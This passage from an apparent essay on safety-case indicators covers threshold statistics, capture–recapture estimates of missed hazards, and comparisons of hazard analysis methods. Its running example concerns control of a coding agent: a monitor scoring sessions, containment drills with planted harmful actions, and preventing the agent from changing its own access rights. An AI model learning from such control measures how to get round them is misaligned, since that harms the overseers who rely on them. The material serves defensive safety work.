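The company could first hold all the agent's code until the session has ended and the monitor has scored it, and prevent the agent from changing its own access rights. This would slow the engineers down but immediately remove much of the danger. The company could then build a monitor that works during the session. Next, it would add to the argument the claim that the team contains a harmful action within 15 minutes, with drill results as evidence. The drill indicator would then test a specific claim with a time limit.

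Restrictions can limit a system without shutting it down. For automated cars, Ratiu and colleagues describe restrictions ranging from lower speeds to bans on certain areas to taking the whole fleet out of service. The time available to respond depends on the size of the fleet and how much the risk has risen.

Sometimes a measurement can come first, since a drill this week might show how tightly the company needs to restrict the agent. But measuring a hazard doesn't control it. Two years before the Bhopal disaster, an audit found that alarms, the flare tower and the gas scrubber were inoperable or inadequate. Leveson writes that Union Carbide didn't follow up to make sure anyone fixed them.

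### Which response fits which omission

| What the comparison found | Response | Example | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hazard without a control | Restrict the system, then build a control | The software discards cone positions older than 100 milliseconds and slows the car | How often it discards a position |
| A control that the argument doesn't credit | Add a claim, evidence and an owner | A mechanic checks the camera's angle after every refit | Share of refits with a recorded check |
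| An assumption that is better enforced than measured | Enforce it | Exceptions to the agent's sandbox rules expire automatically | An occasional test that expired exceptions no longer work |
| An assumption that a foreseeable change could break | Name the change that triggers a review | The monitor's settings suit the current model | Whether a review took place before each new model |
| An assumption that could fail at any time and is hard to enforce | Measure it continuously | Drivers take the wheel within 8 seconds | Share of takeovers that take longer |

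Only the last row needs a continuous indicator from the start. By counting open sandbox exceptions, the company would learn that it had forgotten 40 of them, but automatic expiry would close them. Leveson calls enforcement like this a shaping action, and it usually needs only an occasional check.

A new control can also create a hazard. A car that slows whenever a message is late might surprise the driver behind, so the analysts should examine the change before engineers release it.

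Triggers for review (Leveson's signposts) are easy to define too narrowly. The Department of Energy gives the example of a drinking-water pipe rerouted above a control centre for safety-related motors. The pipe isn't safety equipment, but it creates a new way for the control centre to fail. Similarly, a trigger limited to changes in the cone-finding software would miss an update to the program that delays the cone message.

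It can be hard to tell which claims need operational data. Laxman, Jiby and colleagues (2025), in *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance*, use indicators only where they can't resolve doubts about a claim without such data. In their example, which also concerns construction zones, experts rate how far they accept each of the lowest-level claims and how much information they have. The method converts these ratings into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Uncertainty exceeded the limit of 0.2 for three of the five claims. The researchers looked for reasons to doubt these three and resolved what they could with evidence and further claims.

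They finished with four indicators. One tracks how often the car first detects an object too late. Another appears to track emergency braking in situations that the car hasn't identified, so it might reveal a hazard nobody had listed.

One weakness of the method is that it defines uncertainty as 1 minus the expert's confidence, so a claim that an expert confidently rejects has almost no uncertainty and stays below the limit. Such a claim needs a change to the system or the argument, not more data.

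### The indicator record

Leveson wants a record for every leading indicator, giving the assumption behind it, how and when someone will check that assumption, and what they will do if the assumption fails. She also wants someone to be responsible for checking and following through. The table below gives such records for the late stop and for her example of NASA's independent technical authority, whose safety reviews take longer and longer. Leveson gives no figures or job titles for the NASA case, so the threshold, timing and owner are invented, as is everything in the last column.

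| Field | Slow safety reviews | Late stop |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The authority assesses safety decisions independently | The team contains a harmful action before it is hard to reverse |
| How checked | Days from request to decision, from the review log | Time from planted action to containment |
| When | Every month, for the previous three months | Every quarter, over 100 drills |
| Threshold | Median no more than 50% above the first year's | At most 15 minutes in 95 drills |
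| Action if it fails | Find out why reviews are slower, then change the organisation or programme to shorten them | Hold all the agent's code until the team passes a new set of drills |
| Owner | Head of safety audit, outside the programme | Head of internal audit, outside the agent's team |

Leveson recommends writing down in advance what to do if an assumption fails, because people under pressure find reasons to ignore a warning. For the same reason, the owner may need to work outside the project, since a manager who has already promised a release date is badly placed to decide whether a failed drill matters.

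It also helps to record how the indicator could look good for the wrong reason. NASA's reviewers could shorten their review times by approving waivers without reading them, and Leveson lists routine waivers as a separate risk. An outside engineer could check a sample of approvals to see whether reviewers had read the waivers.

Two recent proposals add useful fields. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases (2025)* gives each monitor an identifier that links the relevant part of the argument to the logs and the response. Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers to derive 16 criteria for documenting defeaters. Several also suit indicators, including what should trigger a new evaluation, what risk remains after a fix, and which objections the team considered and rejected.

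The record should also explain why the original argument lacked the item. Leveson suggests asking this question after an incident that no indicator predicted, because the answer may point to other missing assumptions. A company that finds the omission through a reference analysis can ask it before an incident.

### Arguing that the indicators are adequate

A company can make the case for its indicators inside the safety case itself. Ratiu and colleagues propose an argument whose top claim is that the indicators keep the safety case valid throughout the product's life. Three claims support it:

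- The company has defined enough indicators, including leading ones that give it time to react.
- It collects violations reliably and analyses them in time.
- It responds adequately, by changing the system, its operation or the safety case.

They then raise 11 counterclaims to their own argument, such as that a response may come too late, and propose eight monitors to detect evidence of these problems. One trips when an indicator registers a new violation before staff have finished analysing the last one, a sign that they can't keep up. Another trips when violations continue after the company has responded. Ratiu and colleagues had not yet validated the monitors when they published.

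Their coverage claim concerns only the safety case, so a company that has made a reference comparison can also claim that every in-scope item on an independent list has an indicator or a recorded reason for not having one. The evidence would be the dated list and the matching decisions.

Herd and Heinemann suggest putting leading and lagging indicators under separate sub-claims, partly to avoid counting the same evidence twice. They also suggest increasing the uncertainty of a claim as its data get older, but leave the exact rules to future work. A drill in March would then give the claim about the late stop less support by November.

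### Testing a threshold

A reasonable-looking threshold can raise frequent false alarms if it is set above the barrier's assessed reliability. In Denney and Pai's taxiing example, the engineers had assessed the reliability of the perception failover barrier at 0.75. Denney and Pai added one standard deviation to get about 0.825, or roughly 8 successes in 10, so the indicator allows 2 failures in 10 taxi operations.

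Suppose each operation uses the barrier once and the uses are independent. If the barrier fails with probability q, the chance of exactly k failures in 10 uses is:

C(10, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k uses fail. To find the chance of passing, we add the results for 0, 1 and 2 failures:

Reliability 0.75 (q = 0.25): 0.056 + 0.188 + 0.282 ≈ 0.526

Reliability 0.60 (q = 0.40): 0.006 + 0.040 + 0.121 ≈ 0.167

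The test therefore catches a decline in reliability to 0.60 about 83% of the time, but it also raises a false alarm about 47% of the time when the barrier is still as reliable as the engineers assessed. Even a barrier with a reliability of 0.825 would fail about a quarter of the time.

Denney and Pai chose a conservative threshold so that meeting it would validate the barrier's performance. Missing it is much weaker evidence that the barrier has got worse. But their software shows a missed threshold in red, and an operator who sees red almost half the time will probably learn to ignore it.

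Allowing more failures reduces false alarms but misses more declines:

| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarm at 0.75 | Missed decline to 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2 failures in 10 uses | 47% | 17% |
| More than 3 in 10 | 22% | 38% |
| More than 4 in 10 | 8% | 63% |
| More than 2 in each of two successive sets of 10 | 23% | 31% |
| More than 6 in 20 | 21% | 25% |
| More than 32 in 100 | About 5% | About 6% |

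Herd and Heinemann suggest acting only if a drop in confidence persists, to avoid unstable reactions. The fourth row shows a simple way to do this, but pooling the same 20 uses into one test does better on both measures. Requiring each set to fail the test separately discards information, since a set with 2 failures prevents the alarm even if the other set has 7.

The last row is the most accurate, but the barrier might be much less reliable for most of those 100 uses without anyone knowing. Denney and Pai suppose in one example that only a tenth of taxi operations take place in the relevant conditions. At that rate, collecting the data would take about 1,000 operations.

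With only ten uses, two thresholds are a sensible compromise. After three failures, an engineer could examine each one, which takes little enough effort to be acceptable if the alarm is false. After five, the operator could suspend taxiing in those conditions. Even with the stricter threshold, an operator who ran the test on 12 separate sets of ten uses would have about a 62% chance of at least one false alarm, so the record should state how often the operator runs the test as well as the threshold.

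### Rare events and the 3/n rule

For serious accidents, the count will usually be zero, which is weaker evidence than it looks. If an event has probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

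When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be much lower, but the record alone can't show that.

Denney and Pai's target is at most one runway overrun in a million taxi operations. After 10,000 operations without an overrun, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000, or 300 times the target. Those operations wouldn't rule out the rate of 24 in 100,000 that Denney and Pai estimate after operators relax two barriers. Ruling out a rate above the target would take about 3 million operations without an overrun. The same calculation gives the 600 clean tests for Hauge and Øien's blowdown valve.

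Waiting for the full million operations and allowing one overrun is also not a very reliable test. It would fail an aircraft exactly on target about 26% of the time and pass one with three times the target rate about 20% of the time.

If a rare event has not occurred, its record should show the number of trials alongside the zero count, and the operator should restart the count after any change that could affect the rate. A carmaker that adds up ten million kilometres across five software versions may have only two million that apply to the current version. With no crashes in those two million, the 95% upper limit is 1.5 crashes per million kilometres, five times the limit it would get by counting all ten million.

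## How much a second analysis finds and what both may miss

The closest test of such a check took place at a drinking-water works in Cork, Ireland, that supplies about 120,000 people. Ioannis Dokas, who led the development of the method, EWaSAP, describes the test in *Supporting the Concept of Early Warning Analysis* (Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency, 2014). EWaSAP extends STPA by having analysts ask, for each flaw the STPA finds, what a person or sensor could notice before an accident. *EWaSAP* (2013), a fuller account of the method, argues that the extension is needed because conventional hazard analysis doesn't readily support a search for warning signs.

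### Warning signs at a waterworks

The team studied one hazard, that chlorination stops disinfecting the water. An automatic unit sets the pressure of the chlorine gas, using a sensor that measures how much chlorine remains in the water, and a manager supervises the unit. The team listed 18 flaws in this arrangement and the signs of each. For example, dirt on the sensor can cause false readings, and it shows as grey or dark spots. They also looked for signs that outsiders might notice, such as an odd smell or taste in tap water. Staff told people living nearby what to look out for and how to respond.

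The second analysis produced 43 warning signs, six of which were already in the works' safety management system. Those six all concerned gauges, indicator lights, an alarm or the temperature. The 37 new signs extended the list to the people who install, calibrate and supervise the instruments. They included a missing calibration certificate, an unauthorised installer and the manager's extra working hours.

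But "new" meant only that a sign was missing from the written system. The manager and staff accepted all 43 as genuine because they already used them tacitly in their daily work. Writing such knowledge down is useful, since an experienced operator may retire, but less valuable than discovering a danger nobody knew about.

The staff judged that 14 signs had enough potential impact to add to the system. All 14 were probably new signs, in which case they made up 38% of the new ones. The staff's judgment of importance wasn't independent, because they also ran the system that lacked these signs, and each addition would give them more work.

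The count is also somewhat inflated because six pairs of signs describe almost the same observation. For instance, "no movement" in the chlorine flow meter counts as new, although the system already included a flow meter reading of zero. Merging the pairs would leave 37 signs, 31 of them new.

Dokas compared the signs with a safety management system, not a safety case, and did so for only one hazard. The result is better evidence that a second analysis can suggest missing indicators than that it can find missing hazards.

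### What developers and outsiders report

Comparisons of hazard analyses are more informative about missing hazards. Some of the most favourable results for STPA come from its developers. Sulaman and colleagues describe a study by Fleming and colleagues, including Leveson, of the In-Trail Procedure, which lets aircraft over oceans change height where radar separation standards would otherwise prevent it. Using STPA, Fleming and colleagues identified 19 safety requirements that were in neither of the two official analysis documents. This resembles a reference analysis, since the official documents already existed. Another group that included Leveson compared STPA with the fault tree analysis used to certify a Japanese cargo spacecraft. A fault tree works backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it. The group reported that STPA found all the causes in the fault tree and others.

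Sulaman and colleagues point out that STPA's creators, or people who had helped develop it, ran the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA. The developers may well be right, but they know STPA better than most users and can choose systems that suit it. Teikari (2014) reviewed hazard analysis methods for the Finnish research centre VTT in *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*. He found the experience with STPA very positive so far but wanted more of it to come from independent users.

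Researchers who didn't develop STPA have tended to report smaller differences. In Sulaman and colleagues' own comparison, on the collision-avoidance system, STPA and FMEA took about the same time and found almost the same number of hazards. FMEA did about as well as STPA on software hazards, which STPA's developers had said traditional methods can't identify. STPA gave more detailed causes, and the hazards that it alone found included interactions between components, while those that FMEA alone found did not. However, the reported 18% for these interactions appears to be two hazards. Each method also missed at least eight hazards that the other found, so two analyses can find similar numbers of hazards even when each misses many that the other finds.

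Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System*, compared STPA with HAZOP, in which analysts apply prompts such as "more", "less" and "late" to a design and ask what would follow. Three researchers used STPA and two others used HAZOP on driverless container carriers that share roads with trucks and pedestrians. The two teams found mostly similar scenarios, partly because the methods use very similar prompts. The main difference is that HAZOP analysts look for departures from the intended design, so the method helps little if the design itself is unsafe. The teams had also defined the system together and exchanged some ideas at the start, which may have made their results more alike.

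Extra findings can also be insignificant. Song (2012), in *Applying System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) to Hazard Analysis*, applied STPA to one function of the computerised shutdown system at Canada's Darlington nuclear plant. STPA found more hazards and causes than the plant's earlier FMEA, including some that involved the operator. Song judged the additional ones insignificant. The plant had not ignored any of these hazards, because other safety analyses had already taken the extra information into account.

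Song had few documents and marked some causes "to be decided", so a fuller STPA might have found something important. But this example shows why a company should compare the reference list with everything its safety case relies on. If it compares the list with only one FMEA, it may report omissions that another analysis has already dealt with.

The most controlled evidence comes from *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016). Researchers trained 21 students at the University of Stuttgart in STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis and measured how well they identified software safety requirements. STPA was the most effective but took the longest. The students had similar training, so differences in expertise are less of a problem than in the case studies. But students may struggle with parts of a method that experts find easy, and the researchers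 planned to repeat the work with safety analysts in industry.

### What a shorter list can add

One method can find many more items than another and still miss some that the other finds. In *Results Matter*, MacGregor compares HAZOP with Process Flow Failure Modes (PFFM), in which analysts follow the flow through a plant and consider what happens if each component fails or an operator makes a mistake. MacGregor heads an engineering firm and argues for PFFM, so this is an advocate's comparison. Companies had already completed HAZOP reviews of three oil and gas facilities. MacGregor analysed the same drawings with PFFM before opening the HAZOP worksheets.

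At the first facility, HAZOP had identified 58 distinct causes of possible accidents and PFFM identified 93. At the second, HAZOP had identified 67 and PFFM identified 119. Five of HAZOP's causes at the first facility were missing from PFFM's list, so HAZOP can have found at most 53 of PFFM's 93, or 57%. MacGregor says HAZOP found 63% of them, but that is 58 divided by 93, which doesn't measure how many causes the two lists share. The same calculation gives 115% for one section of the plant, where HAZOP found 15 causes and PFFM found 13.

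Those five causes included equipment location and special maintenance problems. MacGregor says that only people who operated or maintained the facility could have identified them. An analysis based on drawings may therefore produce a longer list of causes and still need interviews with staff.

At the first facility, the HAZOP team found almost as many causes as PFFM in the first section (23 against 24) but far fewer in the last (2 against 10). MacGregor suggests that the team was tired or short of time. There was no such decline at the second facility, so this may not be a general pattern. Still, a reference team can start with the parts of the system that the original analysts examined last, since this takes no extra work.

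Torkildson, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat*, found differences in the kinds of hazard each method identifies. They tried three methods on a three-metre model of a cargo ship:

- A version of FMEA that also covers security mostly found failures of single components, such as a lost communications link.
- STPA, with an extension for security, found more interactions, such as someone setting a route to a dock that hasn't given permission because other ships are leaving.
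- CHASSIS, a method based on how people use the system, found problems in the order of operations, such as an operator who acts before completing the safety procedures.

Torkildson and colleagues used the methods one after another, so the later analyses may have benefited from the earlier ones. The differences still support choosing a reference method that approaches the system differently from the safety case.

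### The method or the analyst?

In most of these comparisons, different people applied each method. For instance, Sulaman did the STPA, while Armin Beer, who had about 25 years' experience in software testing, did the FMEA. Some hazards may therefore appear on only one list because of what the analyst knew.

Several researchers expect analysts to disagree even when they use the same method. Sulaman and colleagues cite the view that two analysts who start with the same information will very probably get different results. Song notes that people may draw different control structures for the same system because they understand it differently. In healthcare, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) report in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* that earlier research found that some methods had low reliability. Leveson cites studies in which separate groups assessed the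 same system and calculated very different accident frequencies. Those studies compared frequencies rather than lists of hazards, but calculating a frequency involves choosing what to include.

Researchers would need at least four teams analyzing the same system, two using STPA and two using FMEA, to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people. If the two STPA lists differed from each other as much as they differed from the FMEA lists, the people would matter more than the method.

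An operator looking for omissions can use a new item whether it came from a new method or from new people, but the difference affects what the operator should pay for. If most of the gain comes from new people, a second team using a familiar method may find nearly as much as one that first has to learn STPA. A single reference list would then also depend partly on who wrote it.

### Estimating what neither list contains

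Two lists can also give a rough estimate of how many items are missing from both. Biologists use the same idea, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, put them back, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about half of all the fish.

For hazards, let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of items on the two lists, m the number they share, and N the unknown total. The share of the second list that the first had already found should be close to the share of all items that the first had found:

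m ÷ n₂ ≈ n₁ ÷ N

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

In the invented coding-agent example, the argument has 20 elements, the reference list has 26 in-scope items, and 18 appear in both. The estimated total is 20 × 26 ÷ 18, or about 28.9. Together the lists contain 28 different items, so the formula suggests that about one is missing from both.

Subtracting the items already seen gives a more revealing version:

items on neither list ≈ (n₁ − m) × (n₂ − m) ÷ m

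Each bracket counts the items found on only one list. If either bracket is zero, the estimate is also zero, no matter how many hazards both lists have missed. Someone who checked Denney and Pai's argument against the bow-tie behind it would find the same nine items on both lists and estimate that nothing was missing.

The estimate also depends heavily on how people match and count the items:

| Lists | n₁ | n₂ | Shared | Seen | Estimated total | Estimated missing |
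|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 20 | 26 | 18 | 28 | 28.9 | 0.9 |
| Coding agent, without the outdated claim about e-mail | 19 | 26 | 18 | 27 | 27.4 | 0.4 |
| Coding agent, with two matches rejected | 20 | 26 | 16 | 30 | 32.5 | 2.5 |
| STPA and FMEA, published counts | 22 | 21 | 13 | 30 | 35.5 | 5.5 |
| STPA and FMEA, with FMEA hazards merged if they match the same STPA hazard | 22 | 19 | 11 | 30 | 38.0 | 8.0 |
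| The same, with the camera-and-radar hazards matched | 22 | 19 | 12 | 29 | 34.8 | 5.8 |

The last three rows use Sulaman and colleagues' lists. The published counts mix two units, and using one unit throughout raises the estimate of missing hazards from 5.5 to 8. Treating the two camera-and-radar hazards as one then lowers it to 5.8. Reporting such an estimate as a single precise number would therefore be misleading.

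### Why the estimate is usually too low

The formula assumes that an item on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This assumption fails when the same person works on both lists. Suppose an engineer who wrote the coding agent's safety case helps with the reference list and reminds the analysts of the two elements they had missed. The reference list now has 28 items and shares 20 with the argument, so the estimated total is 20 × 28 ÷ 20 = 28. The estimated number of missing items falls from about one to zero, although nobody has searched any further.

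Shared documents have a similar effect. If both teams rely on the same design documents, the formula estimates only how many hazards a reader could find in those documents. Any other hazards in the real system do not affect the estimate, however many there are.

The estimate can be far too low even if the teams share nothing, because some hazards are harder to find than others. Suppose a system has 40 hazards. Each team has an 80% chance of finding each of 25 easy ones, but only a 10% chance of finding each of 15 hard ones. On average:

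items on each list = 25 × 0.8 + 15 × 0.1 = 21.5

items on both lists = 25 × 0.8² + 15 × 0.1² = 16.15

estimated total = 21.5² ÷ 16.15 ≈ 28.6

The two lists together contain about 27 hazards and miss 13, nearly all of them hard ones. Both teams found the easy hazards, so their lists overlap heavily and the formula gives an estimate of fewer than two missing.

Psychological biases could lead separate teams to miss the same hazards. Leveson writes that people tend to judge an event likely if they can easily recall an example, and to give more weight to dramatic changes than to slow or cumulative ones. People also often stop searching once they have found one possible cause. Two teams might therefore both list a sudden sensor failure but leave out years of slightly worse maintenance.

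The formula can also give too high an estimate. If one team looks mainly at equipment and the other mainly at management, their lists will share few items even if each is thorough. Failing to notice that two items describe the same thing also raises the estimate. A high estimate is therefore a good reason to check the matching and then consider a third analysis, but analysts have little reason to stop looking just because the estimate is low.

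A third list, made by a new team that hasn't seen the first two, would also provide a more direct test. If 5 of its 25 items appear on neither earlier list, those lists missed about a fifth of what such a team can find. But the third team may share blind spots with the others, so even a third list with nothing new wouldn't prove that every hazard had been found. Song says that neither STPA nor other hazard analysis methods can prove completeness.

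The comparisons above can't show how accurate capture–recapture is for hazard lists, because nobody knows the true number of hazards in those systems. Researchers could test it by planting a known number of faults in a simulated system, giving the design to two teams and comparing the estimate with the real total. Even this test might make the formula look more accurate than it is, since people can only plant faults they have thought of.

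### From a longer list to fewer accidents

Some evidence suggests that finding more hazards would prevent accidents. MacGregor cites a review of 21 major incidents in the United States between 1998 and 2008, which killed 39 people and injured 282. The most frequent contributing factor was that a hazard review had failed to identify a credible cause. However, investigators had the benefit of hindsight, which makes a cause look more credible than it did before the accident. The incident review also doesn't show that a second analysis would have found the missing causes, or that the companies would have acted on them.

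The studies of Cork, Darlington and the collision-avoidance system compared lists, so they didn't measure the effect on accident rates. Measuring it would take a lot of data, even if a reference check and the resulting changes halved the share of sites with a serious accident each year from 1% to 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 4,700 site-years with the check and as many without it.

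Near misses and incident reports would give quicker results, and two healthcare studies suggest how to use them. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (2012), Shebl, Franklin and Barber had two teams each carry out an FMEA on the use of the same two antibiotics, then compared the findings with the hospital's incident reports. Potts and colleagues compared two hazard analysis methods at a clinic for patients on anticoagulants, and checked both against risks that other methods had identified retrospectively. An operator could similarly check whether next year's incidents were on the safety case's list, the reference list, both or neither. Incident reports are an imperfect standard because they contain only what staff noticed and chose to report.

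Someone also has to keep using the new indicators. The Irish project included a trial of a website for reporting warning signs at another waterworks, in County Limerick. According to the EPA's report, people used the website less over time, suggested rewards for timely reports, and worried that it would produce too much information. Some of the experts involved wondered whether a court could use the records after a disease outbreak, which might make people reluctant to use the system. A company could therefore find a real omission and define a sensible indicator for it, but still have no useful data a year later.

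The earlier examples from frontier AI cover only parts of the process. Carlucci and colleagues had no safety case to compare their hazards with, and METR's reviewers started from the developer's argument. If a developer did the full check and published the dated hazard list, how it matched the hazards to the safety case's indicators, and what it changed as a result, outsiders could judge which omissions were important and, later, whether any incident had been on neither list.
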